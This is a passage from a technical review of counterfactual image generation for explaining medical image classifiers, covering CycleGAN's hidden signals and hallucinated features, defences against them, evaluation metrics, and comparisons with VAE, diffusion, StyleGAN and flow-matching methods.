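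Exact pairs do exist when researchers add the feature themselves, for example by printing a letter on half of the X-rays and training a classifier to detect it. They then have each X-ray with and without the letter and know that the classifier relies on the letter, so they can test how well a method recovers a known answer. For a classifier trained on ordinary hospital images, researchers would have to know what it relies on before they could supply the right pair.

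## Experiments on what CycleGAN keeps, hides and invents

Outside medicine, some datasets contain exact pairs. In the Cityscapes dataset, each street photograph has a label map that colours every pixel by what it shows, such as road, car or tree. Researchers can train a CycleGAN on the photographs and the maps as two unpaired collections, then use the pairs to check each translation.

### How much the cycle loss added

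Zhu and colleagues ran this check with parts of the objective removed. They compared each generated label map with the true one. When generating a photograph from a label map, many results would be acceptable, so they ran a network that labels street scenes on each generated photograph and compared the resulting labels with the original map. The overlap score is intersection over union, averaged over the classes.

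| Losses used in training | Labels to photo: overlap | Photo to labels: overlap | Photo to labels: correct pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle alone | 0.02 | 0.02 | 10% |
| Adversarial alone | 0.08 | 0.07 | 53% |
| Adversarial, cycle from labels only | 0.12 | 0.07 | 49% |
| Adversarial, cycle from photos only | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Full CycleGAN | 0.11 | 0.16 | 58% |
| pix2pix, trained on the pairs | 0.18 | 0.32 | 85% |

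(The paper calls the one-way cycles forward and backward. The table takes the label maps as $X$, following the paper's name for the task.)

The cycle loss raised the overlap from 0.08 to 0.11 in one direction and from 0.07 to 0.16 in the other. This is good evidence that the loss helps preserve visible content, because a label map scores well only if it shows the right objects in the right places. The full system still reached only half of pix2pix's overlap on label maps.

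The share of correct pixels is a misleading measure here. With the adversarial losses alone, the generator produced the same label map for every photograph and still got 53% of the pixels right, presumably because most street scenes have a similar layout. The full CycleGAN got 58%, only five points more than a generator that ignored the photograph. Using only one of the two cycles was also not enough, and Zhu and colleagues found that it often made training unstable.

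They also tested a system that replaces the round trip with a direct penalty on $\|x-G(x)\|_1$. Its overlap on label maps was 0.07, no better than with the adversarial loss alone. The penalty works against this translation because a colour-coded map should not match the photograph pixel by pixel. A counterfactual, however, should match its original nearly everywhere, which may be why Oh and colleagues and Khorram and Li found a direct penalty more useful than the cycle loss. The size of the gain on Cityscapes is therefore weak evidence of how much the cycle loss helps a counterfactual.

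### Roof details that the map does not show

Zhu and colleagues noticed that round trips often reproduced the original closely, even when the original held far more detail than the image in between. Chu and colleagues investigated this with a CycleGAN trained on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One photograph shows a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof is solid grey in the generated map, but the dots reappear exactly in the reconstruction. They saw the same thing with nearly every photograph they tried. Amplifying the local contrast of the generated maps revealed a fine pattern in areas that had looked empty.

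They then measured how much the reconstruction depends on this pattern. With $G$ for photograph to map and $F$ for the way back, they added random noise $z$ to the map and computed

$$V=\mathbb{E}\,\|F(G(x)+z)-F(G(x))\|_1,$$

averaged over 50 photographs. $V$ came close to its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of 3/256, or three brightness levels, which is too faint to see. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. But when they smoothed the noise so that neighbouring pixels changed together, $V$ quickly fell to its minimum. $F$ was therefore relying mostly on tiny differences between neighbouring pixels, and much less on the map that a person sees.

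The pattern was also spread out. Chu and colleagues pasted a tree onto a field in a photograph and compared the maps generated with and without it. The maps differed far beyond the tree's position. If a counterfactual generator behaves the same way, an amplified difference image between an X-ray and its counterfactual could show changes in places unrelated to the disease.

In another test, Chu and colleagues found that adding a faint signal to almost any map could make $F$ produce an aerial photograph of their choice. $F$ learned to respond to fainter signals as training went on. In a system like GANterfactual, $F$ also produces the counterfactuals for real images of $Y$. If $F$ has become this sensitive, imperceptible noise in a real X-ray could change its counterfactual, although Chu and colleagues did not test this on medical images.

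### Disturbing the signal

If faint noise destroys the hidden signal, adding noise during training should make the signal useless. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, changed the cycle loss to

$$\|F(G(x)+\Delta)-x\|_1,$$

where $\Delta$ is random noise. Their second defence is an extra discriminator that receives an image and its reconstruction in random order and has to guess which is the reconstruction. An ordinary discriminator never receives a real and a generated image of the same scene, so it has more difficulty noticing small discrepancies.

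They tested both defences on frames from a video game paired with label maps, and on aerial photographs paired with maps. To detect hidden signals, they replaced the colour of every pixel in a generated map with the nearest colour used in real maps, which removes faint signals but leaves the visible map almost unchanged. They then measured how much the reconstruction error increased. No increase would mean that the reconstruction did not depend on a hidden signal.

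| | Game: overlap | Game: increase in error | Aerial: overlap | Aerial: increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 0.157 | 27.4 | 0.175 | 21.8 |
| With noise | 0.167 | 9.2 | 0.187 | 12.3 |
| With guessing | 0.169 | 11.4 | 0.184 | 7.5 |
| pix2pix, trained on pairs | 0.337 | not reported | 0.234 | not reported |

Both defences greatly reduced the hidden signal but improved the translations only slightly. In one game frame, the plain CycleGAN labelled a car as building and tree, yet the reconstruction showed the original car. Removing the hidden signal makes such a mistake visible in the reconstruction but doesn't necessarily correct it.

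Bashkirova and colleagues also lowered the weight of the cycle loss in every version except the one with noise on aerial photographs, which partly confounds the comparison. They report that lower weights alone made the plain CycleGAN's translations of the game frames unreliable, so the weights probably don't explain the whole improvement on those frames.

The overlap scores suggest that CycleGAN learns some of the intended translation and also hides a blueprint of the photograph, whereas *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes it as hiding the blueprint instead of learning the translation. On aerial photographs, the plain CycleGAN's overlap score was three quarters that of a system trained on paired images.

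Chu and colleagues attributed the hiding to the difference in detail between photographs and maps. If that is the cause, counterfactuals should have less of it, because healthy and diseased X-rays contain similar amounts of detail. But Bashkirova and colleagues also translated between computer-drawn videos of two actors performing the same actions, where each frame has exactly one correct translation, and concluded that hiding occurred there too. The noise defence reduced the translation error from 32.5 to 22.2 and the sensitivity to noise from 6.5 to 1.1. The lower sensitivity is only weak evidence of less hiding, since training with noise would teach any network to tolerate it. The guessing defence's reduction to 2.4 is stronger evidence, because that defence doesn't involve noise.

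A later defence removes the fine detail itself. Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Focus on Content not Noise*, trained CycleGANs to turn masks (simple drawings of where cell nuclei lie) into microscope images. In a severe case, the generated image showed a single nucleus, but translating it back restored nearly the whole mask. They therefore filtered out the highest 50% of the generated image's spatial frequencies before translating it back. The discriminators still received the unfiltered image.

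To compare defences, they trained a separate nucleus detector on generated images alone and tested it on real ones. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of nuclei found. A detection counts as correct if its overlap with the true nucleus is at least 0.5, or 0.75 in the stricter version.

| Training images from | F1, overlap 0.5 | F1, overlap 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
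| CycleGAN | 68.6% | 43.3% |
| With low-pass filter | 74.0% | 67.4% |
| With denoising network | 74.7% | 62.4% |
| With noise | 50.3% | 44.5% |

The noise defence's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 37 points over three runs. On a second, more uniform set of images, the filter's advantage over the plain CycleGAN was smaller (85.7% against 77.3% on the stricter test).

Utz and colleagues paired each image with the mask that came back from the round trip, so these scores measure whether those two agree, not whether the generated image preserves the original mask. With all four methods, the generated image still differed from the original mask. When nuclei were missing from the generated image, the filter stopped them from reappearing on the way back, but it did not stop them from going missing in the first place. For a counterfactual, this would make the round trip a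 more reliable test of what $G(x)$ visibly contains, but it would not ensure that $G(x)$ preserves the original input.

These defences may work less well in medicine, because the position of one lesion among four takes only the two bits calculated earlier, far less hidden information than restoring a roof or a car. A generator could store one bit by brightening a random half of the pixels by one level and darkening the rest, or doing the reverse to store the other value. Averaging over all the pixels in a 512 by 512 image shrinks random noise by a factor of 512. Noise of 8 levels, about what Bashkirova and colleagues used for the maps, would shrink to less than 0.02 of a level, so the bit would remain easy to read. It is unknown whether networks learn such a code, but a healthy-looking X-ray could pass these tests and still contain a trace of the lesion.

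### Lesions that come back in the wrong place

The experiments so far translate between different kinds of image. Work on pseudo-healthy synthesis, which removes the disease from a patient's scan, is much closer to a medical counterfactual. *Adversarial Pseudo Healthy Synthesis Needs Pathology Factorization* (2019) shows CycleGAN failures in which the lesion disappears but returns in a different place when the image is translated back. The generator evidently did not hide the lesion's position in the healthy image well enough for it to be recovered. The conflict between removing a lesion and restoring it therefore also occurs within a single type of scan, but a few chosen examples cannot establish how often it leads to hiding and how often to a wrong guess.

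The remedy is to give the return generator the missing information explicitly. In *Pseudo-healthy synthesis with pathology disentanglement and adversarial learning* (2020), a separate mask records the location and shape of the disease, so the healthy image no longer has to carry them. Chu and colleagues had similarly proposed adding a fourth image channel, alongside red, green and blue, where the generator could store whatever the street map lacks.

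With such a map, the generator no longer needs to hide the lesion. The map helps less when a classifier relies on something else, such as a printed letter or a change in overall brightness, because a disease map can't record those. An unrestricted extra channel could, but the generator could also store the ribs there, so the cycle loss would do less to preserve the patient's anatomy.

### Tumours that appear and disappear

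The adversarial loss can also make the translation add or remove whole features to match the target collection. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) produced this fault deliberately in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*. They used simulated brain scans in two MRI settings, Flair and T1, which show the same tissue with different contrast. Translating from Flair to T1 should change the contrast and leave any tumour in place.

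The researchers used 1,700 slices, half with a tumour, and set aside 300 for testing. For CycleGAN, half of the Flair training images always had tumours, while the share of T1 training images with tumours varied across eleven levels from 0 to 100%. At each level, they also trained two other models on matched pairs, for a total of 33 models. These were a conditional GAN, whose discriminator also receives the source image, and a model without a discriminator that only minimised the pixel error (L1). In place of a doctor, a small classifier with 80% accuracy was used to detect tumours in the translated test slices.

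The more tumours CycleGAN's T1 training images contained, the more often the classifier found one in the translated slices. Models trained only on healthy T1 images removed tumours, and models trained only on T1 images with tumours added them to healthy brains. The conditional GAN's results were more stable, but its pixel error still changed with the share of tumours. The L1 model was the least affected, and failed mainly when it had trained without tumours and then had to translate one.

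The classifier was wrong about one slice in five, so its exact counts are unreliable. But random mistakes would tend to weaken a trend like this one rather than create it, and the translated images also show tumours growing and shrinking as the share changes. In some examples the classifier's answer stayed correct across all 33 models even though the tumour visibly changed size, so the counts don't capture all of the distortion.

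Cohen, Luck and Honari conclude that doctors should not interpret such translations directly without tools to verify them. A counterfactual, though, is meant to remove the tumour, and the target collection contains 0% or 100% tumours by design. The risk is that $G$ also changes other features that are more common in one class, like the electrodes in the earlier example. If 2% of normal X-rays and 10% of opaque ones showed electrodes, $G$ would have to add them to at least 80 of every 1,000 normal X-rays. This risk for counterfactuals is an inference from the tumour experiment, which used the same adversarial loss.

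Training on pairs worked best for Cohen, Luck and Honari, but it is not possible for counterfactuals. It is more practical to balance the two collections so that electrodes are equally common in both. This works only for recorded features, and it does not ensure that the electrodes stay with the right patients.

### Swapped digits and flipped brains

A translation can also match the target collection perfectly while mixing up which image becomes which, as the theorem about reshuffled images predicts. Moriakov and colleagues tested whether training finds such solutions. They drew both $X$ and $Y$ at random from the same collection of handwritten digits, so the natural translation would leave every image unchanged. A separate classifier then identified the digits before and after translation.

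The CycleGAN learned to swap digits, for example turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s, and the reverse mapping changed them back. If a network represents a digit's identity separately from the handwriting, any of the 3,628,800 permutations of the ten digits could satisfy the objective. Both collections contained the same kind of image, so a difference between modalities cannot explain the swaps.

The generator's design probably contributed to this mistake. It passed each image through a narrow layer and had no skip connections to carry the original strokes directly to the output, so leaving the image unchanged was harder than usual. But Zhu and colleagues report a similar mistake with their standard generator, which sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings. They suggested that preventing this might require some form of weak labelling. Shrestha and Fu's later method uses such labels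 to match groups separately.

The second experiment used real brain scans and generators with skip connections. Moriakov and colleagues flipped the translated images left to right themselves, rather than finding a flip that training had produced, to test whether the error would change the value of the objective. Accuracy is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, where higher is better. The first column gives the weight $\alpha$ of their direct distance penalty.

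| Weight of direct penalty | Loss | Loss, flipped | PSNR, T1 to Flair | PSNR, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 23.8 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 2.31 | 24.6 | 15.5 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 4.62 | 24.0 | 15.2 |
| 40 | 3.36 | 11.27 | 24.6 | 16.0 |

The fall of 8.4 decibels means the squared error became about seven times as large. Without the penalty, flipping raised the loss by only 0.18. That is small compared with the variation between models, since the model with a weight of 10 reached a total loss 0.37 lower even though its loss included an extra term. For a patient with a tumour, the objective barely differs between the correct side of the brain and the wrong one.

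With a weight of 10, the flipped images had five times the loss of the correct ones, so the penalty made the error easy to detect. But it hardly changed the accuracy of the unflipped translations, and larger weights brought no further benefit. The flip test would be simple to repeat on a system trained to translate between healthy and diseased scans.

### Features that usually occur together

Unpaired methods struggle most when two features almost always change together. If nearly every 7 in the training images is red, a generator that learns to draw 7s will probably learn to draw them in red. Reddy, Dash and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, call such features confounded when a common cause links them. For features $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ that do not affect each other directly, their measure of confounding reduces to twice the mutual information, $2I(Z_i;Z_j)$,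 which is zero when knowing one feature reveals nothing about the other. In their figures, doubling the correlation from 0.1 to 0.2 more than triples the measure, from 0.072 to 0.249, so it is not proportional to the correlation, although they describe it that way. Someone with labelled X-rays could use the measure before training to find which features a CycleGAN is likely to mix up.

Their remedy starts with two collections that differ only in the feature to be changed. To learn to change colour, the CycleGAN trains on 7s of other colours and red 7s, then applies the change to other digits. Two pretrained networks also compare each image with its translation. One penalises a failure to change the intended feature, and the other penalises any change to the feature that should stay the same.

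Reddy and colleagues tested whether the generated images helped to train a better classifier. In the training digits, colour went with a particular digit about 95% of the time, while in the test digits the features were unrelated. Adding the generated images raised test accuracy from 46.4% to 65.6%. On a version that also linked the background colour to the digit, accuracy rose from 43.3% to 92.4%. This is indirect evidence that the generator preserved the digit, because a generator that often changed the digit along with the colour would have produced many wrongly labelled training images.

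The extra penalties were tested only on photographs of celebrities, where the classifier had to recognise hair colour and blond men were rare. Accuracy was 70.6% without generated images, 73.7% with images from a conditional CycleGAN, and 79.6% when the penalties were added. However, the test set contained only blond men, so a classifier that called everyone blond would have scored 100%. The improvement may therefore partly reflect a greater tendency to predict "blond" after training on 10,000 generated pictures of blond men.

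Reddy and colleagues use "counterfactual" for an image with one attribute changed. They use these images to stop a classifier from relying on colour, not to explain its decisions. The same method could help test an explanation. From one X-ray, it could produce one version with only the opacity changed and another with only the electrodes changed. The classifier's response to each would show which of the two features it uses. This requires labels for both features and at least some X-rays in which they occur separately.

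## How other generative models compare

Researchers can check translations of street scenes and aerial photographs against matching maps, but nobody can take an X-ray of the lungs a patient would have had without pneumonia. Researchers therefore need ways to compare counterfactual generators without a correct answer. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues proposed three tests, called composition, reversibility and effectiveness, in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023).

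The tests come from research on causal models, where a counterfactual is an image with one attribute changed, such as the age of a brain in Huang and colleagues' scans. There is usually no classifier to explain, but the problem is the same as CycleGAN's: to change one thing and keep the rest.

### Three tests without a correct answer

Take a picture of a red 4. Its attributes $a$ are the digit and the colour, and the desired attributes $a'$ might be a red 7. Let $Q(x,a,a')$ be the image that a model produces from $x$ when it changes the attributes from $a$ to $a'$, and let $d$ be a distance. Composition measures how much the image changes when nothing is supposed to change:

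$$\text{composition}=d\big(x,\;Q(x,a,a)\big).$$

Reversibility measures how closely the image returns to itself after a change and its reversal:

$$\text{reversibility}=d\big(x,\;Q(Q(x,a,a'),a',a)\big).$$

Lower is better for both. Monteiro and colleagues also repeat each operation up to ten times, so that small errors build up and become visible.

Effectiveness measures whether the counterfactual has the requested attributes. Since nobody can read these off automatically, a separately trained network $P$ estimates them:

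$$\text{effectiveness}=d\big(P(Q(x,a,a')),\;a'\big).$$

For digits, the score is the share of images that $P$ classifies as the requested digit, so higher is better. $P$ also estimates the attributes that should have stayed the same, such as colour.

Reversibility, composition and effectiveness all have counterparts in CycleGAN. Reversibility is the cycle-consistency loss for one image. Composition resembles the identity loss, which compares $G(y)$ with $y$. Effectiveness becomes the flip rate if $P$ is the classifier that the counterfactual explains.

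Monteiro and colleagues ran the tests on coloured handwritten digits, comparing a GAN with a variational autoencoder (VAE), an autoencoder trained so that its codes follow a known distribution. They also included two models that were bound to fail. One returns every image unchanged. The other, a VAE without its encoder, ignores the input and generates a random image with the requested digit and colour.

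| Model | Composition | Requested digit | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the input | 0 | 10.50% | 0 |
| VAE without encoder | 19.04 | 97.08% | 19.04 |
| VAE | 5.98 | 98.68% | 7.67 |
| GAN | 4.92 | 94.28% | 9.22 |

Both of the first two models are useless, yet the first scores perfectly on two of the three tests and the second does well on the third. After ten passes that should have changed nothing, the ordinary VAE's composition error grew to 17.36, so its images resembled the originals little more than random images did.

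The GAN's training directly penalized composition errors, which helps explain why it beat the VAE on the composition test. Monteiro and colleagues considered adding a penalty for reversibility errors, but found in early experiments that it was redundant.

*High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) describes the three properties as necessary and sufficient for counterfactuals in any causal model. A model can therefore have all three and still be the wrong causal model. For example, the translation that mirrored the ribs in the made-up X-ray passes all three tests perfectly, even though pneumonia does not mirror people's ribs.

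### Why reversibility flatters a CycleGAN

CycleGAN training minimizes almost exactly the quantity that reversibility measures, so a low score mainly shows that training succeeded, just as a high flip rate does for a system trained with a counterfactual loss. The score can be low even when the visible image has lost details of the original, because the generator can encode them in a hidden signal.

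A low score can also mean that the model changed too little. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods on handwritten digits. An earlier diffusion method, DiffSCM, had a reversibility error of 1.31, about half that of the paper's own best-preserving model (2.53). But DiffSCM produced the requested digit only 17% of the time, compared with 97% for the paper's model. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) concludes that the three scores can show which model is best only if one model clearly leads on all of them.

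A correct counterfactual sometimes has to score badly. In the example of a lesion that could be in one of four places, an error of zero would be suspicious. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that it is usually hard to know whether a real change can be reversed.

One way to improve the test would be to disturb the image between the two legs of the trip. With faint random noise $\Delta$, the score becomes

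$$d\big(x,\;Q(Q(x,a,a')+\Delta,\,a',a)\big).$$

Saving the counterfactual as a JPEG before translating it back would serve the same purpose. If the reconstruction error is small without the disturbance but large with one too faint to see, the translation back was relying on something invisible. Chu and colleagues' maps would have failed this test at three brightness levels of noise. Some generators are sensitive to noise even without a hidden signal, so it would help to run the same test on a model trained without a cycle loss. The test could miss a signal of only a few bits spread over the whole image, because such a signal could survive the disturbance.

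*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a check that doesn't require converting the image back to the original. It compares several changes made one after another with the same changes made all at once. If a model blurs a face when it adds glasses and restores the detail when it then adds a smile, the result will differ from the image it produces by adding both at once. A model that returns every image unchanged would still pass this check.

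### What the benchmark found

In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024) compared a VAE, a GAN and a hierarchical VAE (HVAE) on digits, faces and brain scans. The HVAE has separate codes for coarse and fine features. They left out reversibility because the changes they tested cannot always be reversed, and added measures of realism and of how little the image changed.

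The next table gives their composition results as perceptual distances, after one pass and after ten. Lower is better.

| | Digits: 1, 10 | Faces: 1, 10 | Brain scans: 1, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.026, 0.075 | 0.295, 0.424 | 0.306, 0.384 |
| HVAE | 0.006, 0.024 | 0.063, 0.200 | 0.101, 0.156 |
| GAN | 0.049, 0.184 | 0.290, 0.462 | 0.268, 0.323 |

The HVAE preserved the originals best on all three datasets. The VAE and the GAN had similar scores on faces and brain scans, but the VAE blurred images while keeping their structure, whereas the GAN produced sharp reconstructions that distorted the brain's grey and white matter. The GAN's error is probably worse for a doctor, because the anatomy is wrong in an image that looks clear.

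The HVAE also usually made the requested changes more reliably. It produced the right digit 97% of the time, against 78% for the VAE and 45% for the GAN. Its error when changing the size of the brain's ventricles was 0.04, compared with 0.20 for the VAE and 0.22 for the GAN. On faces with a larger set of attributes, the GAN produced the most realistic images (an FID of 27.9 against the HVAE's 35.7) but did not keep the person's identity or the background.

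Melistas and colleagues partly attribute the advantage of VAEs in keeping detail to how they compute the counterfactual. For each pixel, the decoder predicts an average $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ under the original attributes, and $\mu^*$ and $\sigma^*$ under the new ones. The new pixel is

$$x^*=\mu^*+\frac{\sigma^*}{\sigma}(x-\mu).$$

The difference $x-\mu$ is the part of the original that the decoder did not reproduce, and the formula carries it over. This has the same advantage as adding a change map. The GAN has no equivalent step, so everything it keeps has to pass through its code. However, this explanation doesn't quite fit the composition results. When nothing changes, $\mu^*=\mu$ and $\sigma^*=\sigma$, so the formula returns the original exactly, yet the VAE's errors are far from zero. The test must have used a different calculation, perhaps with a new code drawn for the second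 image.

The benchmark does not include CycleGAN, so we can learn little about that model from these results. For the brain scans, Melistas and colleagues removed the connections that carry detail from encoder to decoder in an existing GAN, so that it would fit their framework. A CycleGAN keeps large feature maps instead of compressing the image into a small code. But all the GANs in the benchmark did need an extra stage of training, with what Melistas and colleagues call a cyclic cost, to stay close to the originals. The HVAE ignored the requested attributes on faces until they added another training stage, and it failed on faces of 256 by 256 pixels.

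Monteiro and colleagues had already shown that a hierarchical model might fail to make a requested change because the codes that preserve a face also preserve its expression. Their HVAE for faces had 42 sets of codes. When they kept all 42 from the original and changed only whether the person was smiling, the composition error was 3.7 and the F1 score for the smile was 0.85. When they kept only 8 and resampled the rest, the F1 score rose to 0.93, but the composition error rose to 20.9.

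### StyleGAN and the limits of a code

StyleGAN builds an image from a list of style values, many of which control a recognisable feature such as the shape of the eyes. StylEx, a 2021 system, uses StyleGAN to explain a classifier. It trains an encoder and a StyleGAN together, penalising differences between the original and reconstructed images and between the classifier's outputs for them. It then looks for the individual style values that change the classifier's output most. Researchers have since adapted the approach to chest X-rays.

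Identity survives because all the other style values stay the same. One advantage over a round trip is that a user can see the effect of each value separately. But any feature the encoder misses is lost from the start, like the pacemaker wire in the made-up four-pixel X-ray. The penalty on the classifier's output makes the system more likely to keep features that the classifier uses, but not those that matter only to the patient or the doctor.

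Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2023) raise another problem in *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models*. In an earlier study that used StyleGAN on retinal photographs, signs of disease appeared in the image before the classifier changed its decision. The classifier may need a fairly large lesion before it responds, which would be harmless. But the generator may instead have drawn signs that usually accompany the disease but that this classifier ignores.

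### Diffusion models

A diffusion model that starts from pure noise keeps nothing of the original. Ilanchezian and colleagues therefore add noise to the retinal photograph for only half of the 1,000 steps and start removing it from there. With the most common noise schedule, the halfway image is about

$$0.28\,x+0.96\,\epsilon,$$

where $x$ is the original and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Large structures can survive this, because averaging over many pixels cancels the noise. Thin blood vessels are harder to recover.

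A second safeguard works during the removal of noise. At each step, the model estimates what the finished image will look like, and the method shifts the next step in the direction

$$\lambda_c\frac{g}{\|g\|}-\lambda_d\frac{\nabla d}{\|\nabla d\|}.$$

Here $g$ is the direction that increases the classifier's confidence in the target class, and $\nabla d$ is the direction that takes the estimated image further from the original. The weights $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_d$ balance the two. This applies Wachter and colleagues' original trade-off at every step, without mapping the counterfactual back to reconstruct the original.

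The gradient of an ordinary classifier usually produces changes that are hard to see. Ilanchezian and colleagues therefore use the gradient of a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples, and rotate it until it lies within 30 degrees of the ordinary classifier's gradient. This makes the lesions look more natural, but the image then partly shows what the second classifier responds to, and a user cannot separate this from what the ordinary classifier responds to.

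Rasal and colleagues run a diffusion model's generation process backwards, using the image and its attributes, to recover the noise $u$ from which the model would have generated that image. They then generate the counterfactual from $u$ with new attributes. Because $u$ mostly stores low-level structure, they add a code $z$ from an encoder, an approach they call semantic abduction. This code holds high-level features of the face and stays fixed throughout.

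Diffusion models often ignore the requested attributes, so Rasal and colleagues also use guidance. The model predicts the noise once with the request, $\epsilon_c$, and once without it, $\epsilon_\varnothing$, and then exaggerates the difference:

$$\epsilon_\varnothing+\omega(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing).$$

A higher $\omega$ means stronger guidance. The table shows results for adding or removing glasses in 64 by 64 pixel images of faces. F1 measures whether the glasses changed as requested. The last column is the perceptual distance between the counterfactual and the model's own reconstruction of the face.

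| | F1 | Composition | Reversibility | Distance from reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only, no guidance | 94.1 | 0.034 | 0.084 | 0.119 |
| Noise only, $\omega=2$ | 99.1 | 0.130 | 0.211 | 0.171 |
| With code, no guidance | 93.3 | 0.007 | 0.048 | 0.077 |
| With code, $\omega=2$ | 96.9 | 0.130 | 0.185 | 0.096 |

The code clearly helps preserve the face but slightly lowers F1, and guidance has the opposite effects. The first and last rows show that reversibility is a poor measure of preservation. Of the two models in those rows, the unguided one without a code returns much closer to the original (0.084 against 0.185), but its counterfactuals are further from the reconstructed face (0.119 against 0.096).

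The last column also has a weakness, because it starts from the reconstruction and so misses anything the model lost before it changed the glasses. That loss was considerable with guidance, where the composition error was 0.130. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) leaves composition out altogether, on the grounds that it is ill-defined for guided models.

If the model's noise predictions were perfect, running the version without a code or guidance backwards and forwards would also be exactly invertible, like a perfect CycleGAN. The healthy image would therefore still have to contain information about the position of a removed lesion, even though no cycle loss is involved.

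### Flow matching and a direct comparison

Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, train a network to move an image gradually from one class to another. They sort the training images by the classifier's own decisions. For each image $x_0$ in the original class, they take a batch of images from the target class and pick the one, $x_1$, whose VAE code is closest. The network learns a velocity $v$ that should match the straight path between them:

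$$x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1,\qquad v(x_t,t)\approx x_1-x_0.$$

The network also receives both classes as inputs. Sevellec and colleagues make a counterfactual by starting at the original and following the learned velocity from $t=0$ to $t=1$ in 40 steps. A separate loss penalises the network when the classifier does not assign the image to the target class.

What the network preserves depends on how the images are paired. A red car's nearest truck is probably also red and seen from a similar angle, so the network learns to keep colour and angle. It doesn't learn to keep features that the VAE's codes leave out, since the paired images match on those only by chance. When Sevellec and colleagues paired the images at random, the flip rate barely changed, but the counterfactuals as a group were further from the original class (an FID of 125 instead of 117).

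CounterFlow has no cycle loss either, and in theory it is as invertible as the diffusion model. Two paths that start at different points and follow the same smooth velocity field cannot meet, so they cannot end at the same image.

Sevellec and colleagues also ran C3LT, the cycle-consistent latent method, on the same classifier and the same CIFAR-10 photographs, which are small images of animals and vehicles.

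| | C3LT | CounterFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| FID to target class | 115.0 | 62.5 |
| FID to original class | 153.4 | 117.0 |
| Trainable parameters | 481 million | 39 million |

CounterFlow's images are much more realistic than C3LT's. C3LT's lower scores may not be due to cycle-consistency, because it also relies on a VAE and a GAN, and either could limit image quality. A third method, the diffusion-based FastDiME, changed only 16% of the decisions, so its scores are a poor measure of its counterfactuals.

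The table also doesn't show which method preserves the originals better. Sevellec and colleagues treat the FID to the original class as a measure of closeness, but the score would be the same if CounterFlow turned every car into a truck that resembled a different car. Their evidence for preservation is a selection of examples, in which backgrounds stay the same and digits keep their slant and thickness.

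### Two ways to misreport a classifier

A generator that preserves everything it should can still mislead people about the classifier, either by changing features the classifier ignores or by failing to draw features the classifier uses.

Changes to ignored features, like the electrodes in the earlier example, usually come from correlations in the training images. In one of Monteiro and colleagues' experiments, each digit had its own typical colour. When their VAE changed the digit, the colour was off by 10.7% of the colour scale on average, compared with 1.3% when digit and colour were unrelated. In another version, where one image in a hundred had a random colour, they reduced the error to 2.3% by sampling those images more often during training. Rasal and colleagues had the same problem with faces, where adding or removing a smile sometimes removed hair or glasses. They dealt with it by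 giving the model baldness, hats, lipstick and sex as separate inputs that stay fixed.

In most of CounterFlow's examples, the classifier changes its decision early on the path from one class to the other, and the rest of the path makes the image more plausible. A person who sees only the two ends of the path cannot tell which changes were needed for the new decision and which came later. Showing the image at the point where the decision changes would help, though that image might look less realistic.

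A generator may also be unable to draw a feature that the classifier uses. If none of the generator's training images contained a hospital's printed letter, the letter cannot appear in a counterfactual, however much the classifier depends on it. Cohen and colleagues ran an unchanged reconstruction through the classifier, which can reveal the loss of features of the original but would not detect that the generator failed to add a letter.

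Requiring realism can cause the same omission. ACE, a diffusion method that Sevellec and colleagues describe, first computes an adversarial attack on the classifier and then uses the diffusion model to turn it into a realistic change. If the classifier responds to a faint texture that people cannot see, the second step replaces the true reason with a more understandable one.

One test for both faults is to change the classifier and see whether the explanations change too, as they did when Khorram and Li trained a classifier without any 9s. Sevellec and colleagues damaged their classifier less severely by skipping a step that normalises its input, which lowered its accuracy from 94.8% to 86.3%. The flip rate stayed at 100%, and both FID scores changed by less than two points. They present this as a strength because the method does not need an accurate classifier. It could also mean that CounterFlow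 generates much the same trucks whatever the classifier has learned. FID does not compare individual images, so it cannot show whether this is the case.

A system that does not use the classifier when it makes a counterfactual cannot pass this test. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026) mentions one such system for deepfakes, which was trained with a group of detectors but receives no signal from any of them when it makes a counterfactual. It therefore gives the same explanation for two detectors even if they rely on different clues.

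### Counterfactuals without a generator

In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues object to the whole approach because it explains one black box with another. They argue that an audit needs an image close to the original that the classifier labels as diseased, even if it does not look like real disease. If a small, medically meaningless change can alter the decision, the audit should reveal it.

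Their method needs no generator. It uses ReX, a tool that covers parts of an image and records how the classifier responds. For a scan that the classifier considers diseased, ReX finds a small set of pixels that are enough for this decision on their own and that change the decision when covered. Kelly and colleagues call this a complete explanation and compute one in advance for each diseased scan in a reference collection. To explain why another scan was classified as healthy, the method then works as follows:

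1. It finds the diseased scan that is closest to the healthy one, pixel by pixel, and looks up its explanation.
2. It places a small rectangle on the healthy scan, at the position of the pixels in the explanation. A doctor can also choose the position.
3. It moves the brightness of each pixel in the rectangle one step towards the nearest value found in the explanation, and runs the classifier again.
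4. It takes larger steps, and then larger rectangles, until the decision changes or the scan has changed too much. It can then smooth the edges.

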